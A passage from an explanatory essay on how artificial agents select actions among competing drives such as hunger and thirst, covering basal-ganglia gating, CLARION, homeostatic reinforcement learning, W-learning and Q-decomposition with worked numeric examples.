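The agent prefers eating when dopamine is high and resting when it is low. If it had stored only a value of five for each action, a change in dopamine could not have made it prefer one over the other.

A broader objection is that the basal ganglia may not make the final selection. *Basal ganglia*, a chapter of the online textbook Computational Cognitive Neuroscience, describes the direct pathway as promoting many movements at once and the indirect pathway as opposing them. On this view, the basal ganglia strengthen or weaken each movement by degrees, and much of this gating happens before circuits in the midbrain and spinal cord make the final selection.

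According to the textbook, muscles work in parallel and to varying degrees, and the few available recordings from output neurons also show graded activity. Damage to the basal ganglia often disturbs ongoing movement without preventing animals from starting to move. Parkinson's disease does make it hard to start moving, but the textbook suggests that this comes from too many votes against moving. Destroying the basal ganglia would remove those votes along with the rest.

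Both accounts could be right about different regions. Computational Cognitive Neuroscience describes gating as more all-or-nothing in regions concerned with goals and more graded in those concerned with muscles. In an artificial agent, graded gating only works if a downstream component can settle the remaining conflicts. Prescott's robot simply added its commands together, so any command that was only partly blocked still affected its movements.

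The speed of the gate is also uncertain. Fountas and Shanahan, in *Assessing Selectivity in the Basal Ganglia*, identified a selection cycle of around 200 milliseconds and used it to judge the biological plausibility of popular cognitive architectures. ACT-R fires a rule every 50 milliseconds. If each rule needed a 200-millisecond cycle, the four rules for escaping a predator would take 800 milliseconds instead of 200. But the two figures may not measure the same thing, since one selection in the brain could correspond to several rules.

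### Keeping a goal without acting on it

The same kind of gate can control what an agent keeps in mind. According to *Cognitive Control*, the loops between the cortex and the basal ganglia that release movements have counterparts in the prefrontal cortex, which holds rules, goals and plans. An input gate decides whether a goal enters working memory, and an output gate decides when a stored goal influences behaviour. For example, a driver can keep in working memory the fact that they are driving, but use it only when their phone buzzes and they decide to mute it.

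An agent with several drives could use a separate output gate to postpone acting on a need. It could store the goal of drinking while it finishes eating, and let that goal affect its legs only when it reaches water. ACT-R's goal buffer has no such gate. A goal affects which rules match as soon as it enters the buffer, so the modeller would have to write the delay into the rules.

Unless the gate can learn when to open, the theory just moves the decision to an unexplained chooser inside the head. *Cognitive Control* attributes this learning to dopamine. A rise in dopamine makes the gate more likely to open for the same plan in the same context next time, and a dip makes it less likely. Computer models built this way have learned when to gate information and have applied what they learned to new tasks.

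Recordings from rats in a T-shaped maze fit the idea that goals have their own gates. A click signaled the start of a trial, and a later sound indicated which way to turn for food. Neurons in the goal-related part of the striatum fired at the click and around the time of the reward, but not at the later sound. *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* interprets this pattern as a gate that sets the goal at the start of the trial and updates it at the end. The result doesn't show which part of the brain chose the turn.

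### Building a release step in software

A programmer can build a release step without copying the brain. The simplest version releases an action when its bid reaches a threshold. Another uses separate go and stop signals, so the stop signal can cancel an action before it starts. A veto version holds each selected action for a fixed time, then releases it unless a checker blocks it.

Dunovan and Verstynen give the example of someone reaching for a cookie who notices that one of the chocolate chips is a spider. Suppose an agent's bid to reach for food grows by 0.2 every 100 milliseconds, the threshold is 0.6, and a stop signal or veto takes 80 milliseconds to work.

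| Release step | Reach starts after | Latest sighting of the spider that still prevents the reach | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.6 | 300 ms | No way to stop it | A brief surge in the bid releases the action |
| Threshold of 0.8 | 400 ms | No way to stop it | A bid that peaks at 0.7 never leads to action |
| Threshold of 0.6, plus a stop signal | 300 ms | Just before 220 ms | The stop arrives too late |
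| Threshold of 0.6, plus a 100 ms veto period | 400 ms | Just before 320 ms | The checker misses the danger or crashes |

If the agent sees the spider at 250 milliseconds, the stop signal takes effect at 330, which is 30 milliseconds too late. The veto period prevents the reach but delays all other actions by 100 milliseconds. Raising the threshold causes the same delay without giving the agent any way to use what it has just seen.

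The table treats a stop as equally effective at any time before release. Dunovan and Verstynen suggest that the brain's ability to stop an action weakens as the action approaches its threshold. They compare the two pathways to weights on either side of a pulley. The further the pulley has turned towards action, the faster it moves and the harder it is to stop. An agent strongly inclined to eat would therefore need an earlier warning than an undecided one.

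A veto also lets actions through if the checker stops working. The designer could instead require the checker to approve each action, so that a crash would leave the agent motionless. This is closer to how the brain works, since the basal ganglia suppress movement by default. Approval could also come from outside the agent, such as from a person.

Neither default suits every drive. If the checker crashes, an agent that stops eating for a minute is probably safe, but one that can't run from a predator may not be. The designer could require approval for eating but let fleeing go ahead unless the checker blocks it. Another option is to skip the check for fleeing altogether, which would also remove the 100-millisecond delay from the escape response.

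Any action that waits can become outdated, so a safe release step has to check the action's conditions again at the moment of release. Suppose the agent chooses to walk to the water but first spends two seconds finishing chewing. If a predator has arrived at the water by then, the gate should not release the walk just because the agent chose it earlier.

### When the agent ranks one action highest and does another

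An agent with a separate gate can rank one action highest and release a different one. Topalidou, Kase and colleagues (2018) simulate this in *A Computational Model of Dual Competition*. On each trial, two cues with different chances of reward appeared in two of four positions. A "cognitive" loop chose a cue, while a "motor" loop chose a position to move to. Sometimes the cognitive loop chose one cue and the motor loop chose the other cue's position, especially early in a trial, when the signals were still weak compared with the noise.

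Habits can further separate releasing an action from choosing it. In the model, the basal ganglia learn from reward, while the cortex strengthens whatever responses it repeats, whether or not they are rewarded. Both influence the movement, but the habit gradually gains control with practice. An agent can therefore keep making a response after another has become more valuable.

The toy gate shows how this could affect drives. Suppose an agent values drinking at 0.5 and eating at 0.4, and *d* is 1. If the gate receives only these values, the inhibition of drinking is 0 and that of eating is 0.07, so the agent drinks. Now suppose the agent has often eaten at this spot, and the habit adds 0.3 to the bid for eating. The gate then receives 0.7 for eating and 0.5 for drinking. The inhibition of eating is 0 and that of drinking is 0.06, so the agent eats, although it still values drinking more.

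A cue can have the same effect if it is a direct input to the gate. The sight of food might add 0.3 to the bid for eating without changing how much the agent values a meal. Similarly, the sight of the garage prompted the distracted man to put on his gardening boots.

Persistence creates a milder version of the problem. In simulations without the robot, Prescott and colleagues found that a competing action sometimes needed 176% of the current action's salience to replace it. At that ratio, if an agent were eating and eating had a salience of 0.4, drinking would need a salience of just over 0.7 to take over. If drinking had a salience of 0.6, the agent would keep eating even though drinking ranked higher.

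The gap also means that an agent can learn something without showing it in its behaviour. Topalidou and colleagues predicted that if the output of the basal ganglia were blocked before learning, an animal would choose at random but still learn which cue was better. They report that experiments with monkeys confirmed this.

An agent that learns from reward must keep track of which action it released. Suppose it selects drinking, which it values at 0.5, but habit makes it eat instead, and the meal brings a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 0.2, crediting the selected action would raise the value of drinking to 0.6, although the agent never drank. To prevent this, the gate can send the learning system a copy of each command it releases, so that the reward is credited to eating.

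## Where do drives enter the architecture?

For thirst to make drinking valuable to an agent, the designer has to connect it to the control architecture, and there are four main places to do so. Thirst can lead the agent to adopt the goal of finding water, raise the value of drinking relative to other actions, or determine how much reward a drink brings. It can also change how the agent processes information, for example by making it plan less carefully. Even when the agent values drinking more than eating, a habit or a cue can still make it eat.

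A drive that acts only on reward changes behaviour slowly, as hunger does in ACT-R, while one that acts on goals or action values can change it immediately.

Surveys disagree about which architectures have drives. Yang (2023), in *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics*, credits Soar, ACT-R and CLARION with motivation, but only CLARION has hunger and thirst built in. One reason for such differences is that an agent can have features that its architecture lacks. For example, a programmer can write rules for hunger in Soar, but the next programmer has to write them again because Soar doesn't include them. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found it so hard to separate agents' features from those of their architectures in published work that they listed every ability an architecture's agents had shown.

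### Choosing a goal: CLARION

Ron Sun designed CLARION with four subsystems. The action-centred subsystem chooses actions, and the non-action-centred subsystem stores general knowledge. The motivational subsystem contains the drives, and the metacognitive subsystem uses them to set goals and adjust the other parts. Each subsystem has an explicit level, made of rules and symbols, and an implicit level, usually a neural network.

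Sun's paper *Motivational Representations within a Computational Cognitive Architecture* puts drives on the implicit side and goals on the explicit side. Many drives can be active at once, but the agent pursues one goal at a time. The drives include hunger, thirst, sleep and avoiding danger, as well as social ones such as fairness, honour and the wish to belong.

Wilson, Helie and Sun, in *The Motivational and Meta-Cognitive Subsystems*, give this formula for the strength of a drive:

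strength = gain × stimulus × deficit + baseline

The deficit measures how much the agent lacks something, and the stimulus measures how relevant the current situation is to that need. The gain sets how strongly the agent responds to the need in general, so agents with different gains have something like different personalities. The baseline is the drive's strength when the other terms are zero.

Suppose all gains are 1 and there is no baseline. The agent has a food deficit of 0.9, but the only food is far away, so its stimulus is 0.2. The water deficit is 0.4, and water is fairly close, with a stimulus of 0.5. Multiplying deficit by stimulus gives hunger a strength of 0.18 and thirst 0.20, so thirst is slightly stronger. Adding them instead would make hunger stronger, at 1.1 to 0.9.

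Wilson and colleagues also give a version in which the deficit has an effect even without a stimulus. It replaces stimulus × deficit with the larger of that product and a fixed fraction of the deficit (0.30 for food). In the table, the fraction is also 0.30 for thirst, and the gains stay at 1.

| Rule | Hunger (deficit 0.9, stimulus 0.2) | Thirst (deficit 0.4, stimulus 0.5) | Starving, no food in sight (1, 0) | Full, beside a feast (0, 1) |
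|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Add | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Multiply, with a minimum of 0.30 × deficit | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 |

Multiplying makes the agent opportunistic, but a starving agent that can't see food has no hunger and so no reason to look for any. Adding gives a full agent next to a feast the same hunger as a starving one. The third rule avoids both problems and reverses the result of the first example.

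A baseline can't replace this minimum because it doesn't grow with the deficit. It can also cause trouble by keeping a drive active when there is no deficit. Wilson and colleagues give the drive for company a gain of 0.50 and a baseline of 0.20, so that drive would still be 0.20 in an agent with no need for company. This is stronger than the hunger of 0.18 under the multiplying rule.

The metacognitive subsystem then scores each possible goal by adding up the drives it would serve:

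goal strength = Σ (relevance of the goal to the drive × strength of the drive)

where the sum runs over all the drives. Relevance measures how well the goal has served that drive in the past. Suppose the agent can walk to the food, to the water or to a riverbank that has a little of both. The first two goals each have a relevance of 1 to one drive and 0 to the other, while the riverbank has a relevance of 0.6 to both. With hunger at 0.18 and thirst at 0.20, the food scores 0.18, the water 0.20 and the riverbank 0.6 × 0.38, or about 0.23. The agent goes to the riverbank.

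Tyrrell found this kind of compromise missing from mechanisms that pick one need first. CLARION can also pick one need first, by finding the strongest drive and choosing the goal that serves it best, but Wilson and colleagues prefer to count all the drives in each goal's score. They also give the current goal a bonus to keep the agent from flipping between goals. If the agent were already walking to the water and the bonus were 0.05, the water would score 0.25 and the agent would keep going.

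A simulation shows that the gains can affect how long an agent lives. Up to 120 CLARION agents searched a grid for food, each with drives for food, reproduction and honour that competed to set its goal. Agents could keep the food they found or give part of it to a common store. Those with a higher gain for food generally lived longer, but the gains made little difference when food was scarce, because all agents then had to concentrate on food. The simulation did not include agents whose drives acted without goals, so it doesn't show whether the explicit goal helped.

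An explicit goal lets the agent plan, remember what it is doing and combine several needs in one choice, but it leaves out how urgent a need is. "Find water" is the same goal whether thirst is 0.3 or 0.9. For the agent to take more risks when a need is urgent, the action-centred subsystem needs the drive's strength as a separate input.

### Biasing the value of an action

A drive can also act on the agent's behaviours directly, without an explicit goal in between. Gershenson and González, in *Dynamic Adjustment of the Motivation Degree in an Action Selection Mechanism*, describe a simulated animal that does this. They objected to adding internal and external signals because a strong external signal could then trigger a behaviour that the animal barely needed. They also objected to multiplying them, because if either signal is near zero, the other hardly matters. Their own rule mixes the two.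 Without its connection weights and a feedback term, it is

activation = need × (α + external signal)

where α sets how much the need counts on its own. If α is 0, this is simple multiplication. If α is higher, a hungry animal can start looking for food before it sees any. If the need is 0, so is the activation, however much food is around.

In the earlier example, hunger has an activation of 0.9 × (α + 0.2) and thirst 0.4 × (α + 0.5). Thirst is stronger when α is 0, the two are equal at 0.04, and hunger is stronger above that. When α is 0.7, the starting value in Gershenson and González's experiment, hunger has an activation of 0.81 and thirst 0.48.

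The animal learns α from experience, with a separate value for each need. This value rises when the need is above a threshold and the animal perceives nothing that could satisfy it, and falls when the need is below the threshold and the animal perceives something that could. Otherwise it stays the same.

Gershenson and González put two very hungry animals in separate environments, one with plenty of food and one with none. The animal without food explored until its α for hunger reached the maximum. The other ate, then wandered while its α fell to the minimum. The researchers then set both animals to the same level of hunger. The animal that had found no food began to explore, while the other kept wandering and would not explore until it was hungrier.

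This was a demonstration with two animals, not a statistical test. It does show that a single number, the α for hunger, can record whether food has been scarce. But α doesn't record where the food was or which action led to it, and it can be out of date. If the food ran out in the rich environment, the animal there would start searching later than it should.

Gershenson García, González Pérez and Negrete Martínez, in *Action Selection Properties in a Software Simulated Agent*, gave their earlier version of this animal a behaviour for approaching food and water together, which required both hunger and thirst. When the animal was equally hungry and thirsty, it chose a place with both over places with only one. This design has another limit, because the programmers had to list the compromise as a separate behaviour. CLARION's formula would have produced it by adding up the drives, as long as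 somebody had supplied the relevance numbers.

### Supplying the reward

ACT-R and Soar leave it to the modeller to decide what a meal is worth. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, calculate it from the state of the body. Each quantity that the body regulates, such as its glucose level or temperature, has a set point, its ideal value. If *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on are the distances from the set points, the drive is

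*D* = (*d*₁ⁿ + *d*₂ⁿ + …)^(1/*m*)

and the reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces *D*. Keramati and Gutkin use "drive" for this single total, so hunger and thirst are two distances that contribute to one drive.

Suppose an agent is 6 units short of food and 2 units short of water, with *n* = 4 and *m* = 2. *D* is then the square root of the sum of the shortfalls' fourth powers, √(1,296 + 16), or about 36.2. One unit of food lowers *D* to √(625 + 16), or about 25.3, which gives a reward of about 10.9. One unit of water lowers it only to √(1,296 + 1), or about 36.0, which gives a reward of about 0.2.

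The exponents determine how strongly the agent favours its larger need.

| *n* and *m* | Reward for one unit of food | For one unit of water |
|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 2 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| 4 and 2 | 10.9 | 0.2 |

With both exponents at 1, a bite is worth the same to a starving agent as to a slightly hungry one. Keramati and Gutkin require *n* > *m* > 1 because the reward then has four properties that they find in animals.

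- A larger meal earns more. Two units of food earn 19.7.
- Food earns more when the agent is hungrier. If it were only 2 units short of food, one unit would earn 1.5.
- Other needs make food less rewarding. One unit of food earns 11 if the agent isn't thirsty at all, but only 7.1 if it is also 6 units short of water.
- The agent avoids risk. A certain unit of food earns 10.9, while an even chance of two units or nothing earns 9.9 on average.

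These properties hold only while the agent is below its set points. An agent that keeps drinking after reaching the set point moves away from it again, so the extra water earns a negative reward, which makes a separate rule for satiety unnecessary.

Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an agent that maximises this reward keeps its body as close to the set points as possible over time, provided that it discounts future rewards. Suppose *D* is 10, and one plan lowers it to 0 at once while another lets it rise to 20 before lowering it to 0. Without discounting, both plans earn 10, because the second loses 10 and then gains 20. The agent would then have no reason to avoid the second plan, even if it nearly starved before eating. If the agent values a reward one step away at 90% of an immediate one, the second plan earns only −10 + 18, or 8, so it chooses the first.

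This kind of reward can teach an agent to act before a deficit appears. Keramati and Gutkin modelled an experiment in which animals received a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of alcohol that lowered their body temperature. Over eight days, the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the researchers gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm up in advance. The simulated agent learned the same response because warming up early kept its temperature closer to the set point. A rule that triggers action only after a deficit passes a threshold could not produce this behaviour.

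Keramati and Gutkin tested whether an agent that learns from deficits has to come close to death to find out that large ones are bad. Their agent started 30 units from its set point with no knowledge and could move one unit in either direction on each trial. In a million trials, it never went more than 40 units from the set point. Among 100,000 such agents over 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61 units. The agents could learn this way because they moved in small steps, and each step away from the set point brought a small punishment before the danger became serious, whereas an agent in a world with poisonous berries or cliffs would get no such warning.

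#### What the agent stores

Even with this reward, learned values can lag behind the agent's current hunger, as ACT-R's utilities did. Suppose the agent has learned that eating is worth 10.9, and its deficits then swap, so that it is 2 units short of food and 6 short of water. If it stored only that value, it would still prefer to eat. Keramati and Gutkin offer two solutions. The agent can learn a separate value for each combination of internal and external states, which takes many meals. Or it can learn what each action provides, such as one unit of water, and calculate the reward from its current deficits. The second method immediately gives a reward of 10.9 for drinking and 0.2 for eating.

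With the second method, the drive both supplies the reward and biases the agent's choice between actions. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* extends this by modelling how the brain adjusts learned values to the state of the body. Animals seem to use both fast and slow methods. In conditioning experiments, changing a reward's value can immediately alter how strongly an animal responds to a signal for it. Some other learned responses change only after the animal has experienced the reward in its new state.

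The agent also has to estimate the reward before its body has absorbed the food, and Keramati and Gutkin propose that it does this by taste and smell. This explains why thirsty animals that had learned to peck a key for water switched to a new key when it delivered water to the mouth, but not when it delivered the same amount directly to the stomach. The theory also explains the appeal of saccharin, which tastes as if it would reduce hunger but contains no calories. An agent built this way can therefore pursue something that doesn't meet its needs. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to salt, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* combines it with deep learning.

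The formula puts all needs on a common scale, but their relative weights depend on the units the designer chooses. If the designer measured water in half-units, the agent would be 4 short instead of 2, and the reward for the same drink would be about 3.2 instead of 0.2. Some drives also fit the formula badly. An agent that runs from a predator isn't refilling anything, so the designer would have to invent a level of safety with a set point. CLARION avoids this by using the agent's certainty that the danger is real, instead of a deficit, in its formula for danger.

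#### Emotion as a reward in Soar

An agent can also get its reward from emotion. Marinier, Laird and Lewis (2009), in *A computational unification of cognitive behavior and emotion*, added emotion to Soar using appraisal theory, which holds that emotions come from judging how a situation relates to one's goals. Their agent appraises each event on dimensions such as how sudden it is, how relevant it is to the current goal and whether it helps or hinders that goal. The agent needs most of these judgements anyway to decide what to attend to and what to do next, so emotion requires little extra work.

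The intensity of the emotion is the average of the numeric appraisals multiplied by a surprise factor:

surprise = (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*) + *p* × *e*

where *p* is how likely the agent thought the predicted outcome was and *e*, from 0 to 1, is how far the actual outcome differed from the prediction.

In the demonstration, one of two lights comes on, and the agent has to press the matching button to turn it off. The agent is certain that a light will come on. When one does, all the relevant appraisals are 1, so the agent feels joy with an intensity of 1. It then compares the event with its prediction and finds no difference. With *p* at 1 and *e* at 0, the surprise factor is 0, and the joy disappears. In another version, the button doesn't work and the light stays on. Now *e* is 1, so the surprise factor is 1 and the agent has a strong negative emotion.

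Marinier and Laird had already used such feelings as a reward in 2008, for a Soar agent learning to navigate a simple maze. The agent learned faster than one rewarded only at the goal, because its feelings gave it feedback along the way. This feedback helps when a thirsty agent has to take a hundred steps before it can drink.

Under this formula, however, a reward based on the emotion's intensity alone would be close to zero for a reliable meal, no matter how hungry the agent was. Suppose a hungry agent is 90% sure of finding food at a bush, and its other appraisals average 0.8. If the food is there, the surprise factor is 0.1 and the emotion's intensity is only 0.08. If the food is missing, the intensity is 0.72. Keramati and Gutkin's formula, by contrast, would give the meal the same reward whether or not the agent expected it.

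Marinier and colleagues avoided multiplying the appraisals together because a single zero would cancel the rest, though their surprise factor can still cancel everything. Multiplying stimulus by deficit has the same weakness. Appraisals can represent progress, surprise and who is to blame, which a deficit formula leaves out. But they don't measure need, so hunger can affect the emotion only if the programmer writes rules that make food more relevant or more pleasant to a hungry agent.

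### Changing how the agent processes information

Hunger and fear can also change how well an agent perceives, remembers and plans. In a simple example, the simulated animal of Gershenson García and colleagues starts to lose strength and "lucidity" when its hunger, thirst or fatigue gets very high. It then takes smaller steps and can't see as far. This makes food harder to find when the animal needs it most, so the designers had a reason to make it search early.

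In CLARION, drives can affect whether the explicit rules or the implicit network chooses an action. Wilson and colleagues suggest a curve shaped like an upside-down U:

probability = *ax*² + *bx* + *c*

where *x* is a combination of drive strengths, such as their average, and *a* is negative. With invented values of −2, 2 and 0.4, the probability is 0.58 at a drive strength of 0.1, 0.90 at 0.5 and 0.58 again at 0.9. If this is the chance of using the explicit rules, the agent is most deliberate when its drives are moderately strong.

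They used such a curve to model an experiment in which people saw a Black or White face and then had to identify an object as a gun or a tool. Some did this privately, while others expected a public setting. In the model, the public setting and a person's general anxiety strengthened the drive for honour, and the curve converted that strength into a degree of control by explicit rules, which identified objects by their features. When the rules were not in control, the implicit network chose the answer, and stereotypes could affect it. The drive therefore affected accuracy without adding a new goal.

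#### Psi theory

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner made such changes central to his Psi theory, which others have since used in conversational agents. A Psi agent needs physical things such as food and water, but also company, certainty about what will happen, and competence, meaning confidence that it can cope. Each need works like a tank, and when a tank runs low, the agent has an urge to refill it. The agent chooses what to pursue by weighing the strength of each urge against the chance of satisfying it.

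The needs also set several general controls. One is the agent's level of activation, its readiness to act quickly. Another is the resolution of its perception and planning, which usually falls as activation rises. A third is the selection threshold, how much stronger another urge must be to replace the current one. In Psi theory, an emotion is a pattern of these settings, not a separate signal. A frightened agent, for example, is highly activated and pays little attention to detail.

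Lower resolution can change which need the agent serves. In the earlier Soar example, the agent drank first because that kept its highest deficit to 85, against 95 if it ate first. If urgency made the agent plan only as far as the first source, the highest deficit in its plan would be 80 if it ate first and 85 if it drank first, so it would eat first. Its needs and scoring rule would be the same, but the shorter plan would lead it to a worse choice.

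A shallow plan takes less time, so it can still be a good choice when a predator is close. The selection threshold also lets persistence vary with the situation, which a fixed margin can't do. But the controls apply to everything the agent does. Low resolution caused by fear would also make the agent worse at finding food, and the designer couldn't tell from the settings alone which need had caused them.

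#### ACT-R with a simulated body

Christopher Dancy's ACT-R/Φ connects ACT-R to HumMod, a large simulation of human physiology that includes hormones, circulation and body fluids. A stressful event changes the simulated hormone levels, which change settings in ACT-R, such as how reliably it retrieves facts. The model's actions can in turn affect the simulated body. Dancy and his colleagues used the system to study how stress affects people doing mental subtraction.

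This design can represent slow effects that a single number for hunger leaves out. Stress hormones, for example, remain in the body after the danger has passed, so a predator could still affect the agent's memory after the agent had escaped. Different needs can also interact through the body without a separate rule for each pair. However, the design requires a very large number of variables, and the modeller still has to decide how each hormone affects ACT-R.

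A change in settings also can't direct the agent toward what it needs. If thirst doubled the noise in the earlier ACT-R example, the better rule would fire 67% of the time instead of 80%, whether it was for drinking or eating. Thirst would make the agent less consistent, but no more likely to look for water. To make the agent seek water when thirsty, the designer also has to connect thirst to a goal, an action value or a reward.

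### Counting a drive twice

Connecting a drive in several places can make it count more than once. Suppose the reward for eating or drinking equals the food or water deficit at the time. An agent that has usually eaten with a food deficit of 0.8 and drunk with a water deficit of 0.4 has learned values of 0.8 for eating and 0.4 for drinking. If its designer also multiplies each value by the current deficit, so that the agent responds to its needs at once, each drive counts twice, first in the learned value and again in the multiplier.

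| | Learned value | Current deficit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Drinking | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

The agent eats, although it is much thirstier than it is hungry. Its learned values already include its past hunger and thirst, and multiplying those values by the current deficits does not remove their effect.

The designer can prevent the error by counting the strength of each need only once. The agent could store what each action provides and calculate the action's value from the current deficits, as in Keramati and Gutkin's second method. Alternatively, since drives choose the goal in CLARION, the reward can depend only on whether the agent achieved it. A successful drink then earns a reward of 1 however thirsty the agent is, so the agent learns how to get water, while its current thirst affects when it looks for it.

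## By what rule should competing drives be settled?

Even if the agent counts each drive only once, it still needs a rule for turning the values from several drives into one action. Suppose it can eat, drink, or move to a point midway between the food and the water, where it can get a little of both. Its hunger module and thirst module have each learned what these three actions are worth to their own drive.

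| | Eat | Drink | Midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to hunger | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Value to thirst | 0 | 9 | 6 |

Winner-take-all picks the action with the largest single value. Summing adds up each action's values and picks the action with the highest total. Strict priority for hunger compares actions by their hunger values and uses thirst only to break ties, much as Soar uses numeric preferences only when its symbolic ones leave several candidates. The worst-case rule scores each action by its lower value and picks the action with the highest score.

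| Rule | Eat | Drink | Midway | Choice | Choice if thirst's values triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 10 | 9 | 6 | Eat | Drink |
| Sum | 10 | 9 | 12 | Midway | Drink |
| Strict priority for hunger | 10 | 0 | 6 | Eat | Eat |
| Worst case | 0 | 0 | 6 | Midway | Midway |

In the last column, the designer measures thirst in units a third of the size, so its values triple to 0, 27 and 18. The agent's body hasn't changed, and the thirst module ranks the actions in the same order, but winner-take-all and summing both switch to drinking.

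### Why drives need a common scale

Two thirst values can be compared directly, but comparing a thirst value of 9 with a hunger value of 10 requires a rule for converting between the two drives' units. Winner-take-all and summing both assume that one unit of hunger counts as much as one unit of thirst.

Summing the drives' values tolerates more scaling error here than winner-take-all does. Suppose the designer multiplies thirst's values by *k*. The sums are then 10 for eating, 9*k* for drinking and 6 + 6*k* for midway, so midway wins for any *k* between 2/3 and 2. Under winner-take-all, the agent switches from eating to drinking once *k* passes 10/9, an error of 11%. The exact exchange rate between drives therefore matters less when a good compromise is available.

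Strict priority avoids the problem by ignoring how thirsty the agent is, so the agent would eat even if it were about to die of thirst. The worst-case rule depends on units, although the table doesn't show this because eating and drinking both score zero under that rule. Suppose one action is worth 8 for hunger and 3 for thirst, and another is worth 4 and 5. The second has the better worst case, at 4 against 3, but tripling thirst's values makes the first better, at 8 against 4.

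Keramati and Gutkin's reward puts food and water on one scale by measuring both as distances from set points, but the designer still chooses the units. Once the values share a scale, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports adding them. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy serves one party better without serving another worse. According to *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, the theorem shows that if the parties agree on how likely each outcome is, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a fixed, weighted sum of their utilities. The theorem does not specify the weights, and in the table each of the three actions wins under some choice of them.

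The theorem also explains why summing rejects some compromises. If midway were worth only 4 to each drive, no weights would rank it first, but the worst-case rule would still choose it. An agent that ate half the time and drank the other half would average 5 for hunger and 4.5 for thirst, which is better for both drives than midway. This assumes that the agent loses nothing by switching, which is rarely true.

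### Giving control to the drive that would lose most

Another approach is to ask how much each drive would lose if it didn't get its way. Humphrys, in *Action selection in a hypothetical house robot*, argued that learned values already contain this information, because they record how much a module wants an action as well as which action it wants. Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a rule called W-learning. Each module proposes its favourite action with a weight W, and the module with the highest W gets control. Every other module then moves its W towards

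*Q*(*x*, *a*) − (*r* + γ·max *Q*(*y*, *b*))

The first term is the value the module predicted for its own best action *a* in situation *x*. The bracket is what it got instead, a reward *r* plus the discounted value of its best action *b* in the new situation *y*. The difference is the module's loss from not being in control.

The module in control does not update its W. It loses nothing while in control, so updating would pull its W towards zero until another module's W exceeded it, and the competition would never end. The other modules' Ws rise as they record their losses, until one module has a W that none of the others can match.

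Humphrys gave an example in which W-learning finds a better action than winner-take-all. In a version with hunger and thirst, going north is worth 1.1 to hunger and 0 to thirst, while going east is worth 1 to hunger and 0.9 to thirst. Winner-take-all selects north because 1.1 is the largest value. W-learning selects east because thirst would lose 0.9 if the agent went north, while hunger would lose only 0.1 if it went east.

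In the main table, however, W-learning selects eating. The hunger module's loss would be 10 if the agent drank, and the thirst module's loss would be 9 if it ate. Going midway would limit the larger loss to 4, but W-learning cannot select it because it is not the highest-valued action for either module. W-learning also requires the modules' values to be on a common scale. If the thirst module's values tripled, its loss would be 27 and the agent would drink.

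#### The house robot

Humphrys compared several rules in a simulated house, where a robot had to vacuum dirt, put out fires, watch strangers, keep out of the family's way and return to a plug to recharge. The robot scored 5 points for putting out a fire and 1 for picking up dirt. It lost 1 point for getting in a family member's way, and less for each step that a fire burned or a stranger went unwatched.

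| Method | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|
| One learner for all the goals | 6.285 |
| Hand-written strict priority: fire, then people, then dirt | 8.612 |
| W-learning, with each module sensing only what concerns it | 13.446 |
| Separate modules with a learned switch | 13.641 |
| W-learning, with weights based on the full situation | 14.871 |
| Winner-take-all | 15.313 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 18.212 |

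Negotiated W-learning calculates the modules' losses at each step. It starts with a random module as leader, and each of the others calculates how much it would lose if the leader's action went ahead. If the largest of these losses exceeds the leader's W, which starts at zero, the module with that loss becomes the leader and the calculation repeats. With eight modules, this took an average of 2.3 rounds per step. The method works only if every module can evaluate the others' actions, which was possible here because they all chose from the same nine moves.

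Winner-take-all did better than both ordinary versions of W-learning, which Humphrys attributed to the house. When one module could help another by making a small detour, their destinations usually lay in similar directions, so the second module lost little even without the detour. He considered it an open question which rule was better in general.

The scores also depended on a search for good reward sizes. A module with larger rewards has larger values and losses, so it wins more often. For winner-take-all and each kind of W-learning, a genetic algorithm tried many combinations of reward sizes and kept those that scored well in the house. In the best combination for ordinary W-learning with limited senses, picking up dirt earned 0.93 and reaching the plug 0.01. The search therefore set the exchange rates between drives. The hand-written program had no such search, so its low score is weak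 evidence against strict priority in general, and Bryson's tuned priority list did far better in Tyrrell's world.

### Adding up the values

Humphrys described a rule that sums the modules' values but did not test it. Russell and Zimdars built a learning method around it in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003). Each module has its own reward function and learns a value for every action. A central arbitrator adds these values and selects the action with the highest total.

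Because each module reports a value for every action, the arbitrator can choose an action that no module ranks highest, such as going midway. Summing these values differs from averaging the modules' commands. If the midway position were bare ground, worth 0 to both drives, summing would send the agent to eat, whereas averaging a command to walk west with an equal command to walk east would leave it standing on the bare ground. *Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers both a "hard" selector, which runs one module at a time, and a "soft" one, which weights several. The agents' modules can include hand-written rules as well as learned skills.

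#### When each module expects to be in control

Adding the values can go wrong if the modules learn them separately. In ordinary Q-learning, a module values an action by assuming that it will get to choose its own best action at every later step. But the modules share one body, and the arbitrator may choose a different one.

Suppose the agent can also wait for one step and then choose again. With a discount factor of 0.9, the hunger module's value for waiting is 0.9 × 10, or 9, calculated as if the agent will eat next. The thirst module's value is 0.9 × 9, or 8.1, calculated as if the agent will drink next.

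| Action | Hunger | Thirst | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Drink | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Midway | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Wait | 9 | 8.1 | 17.1 |

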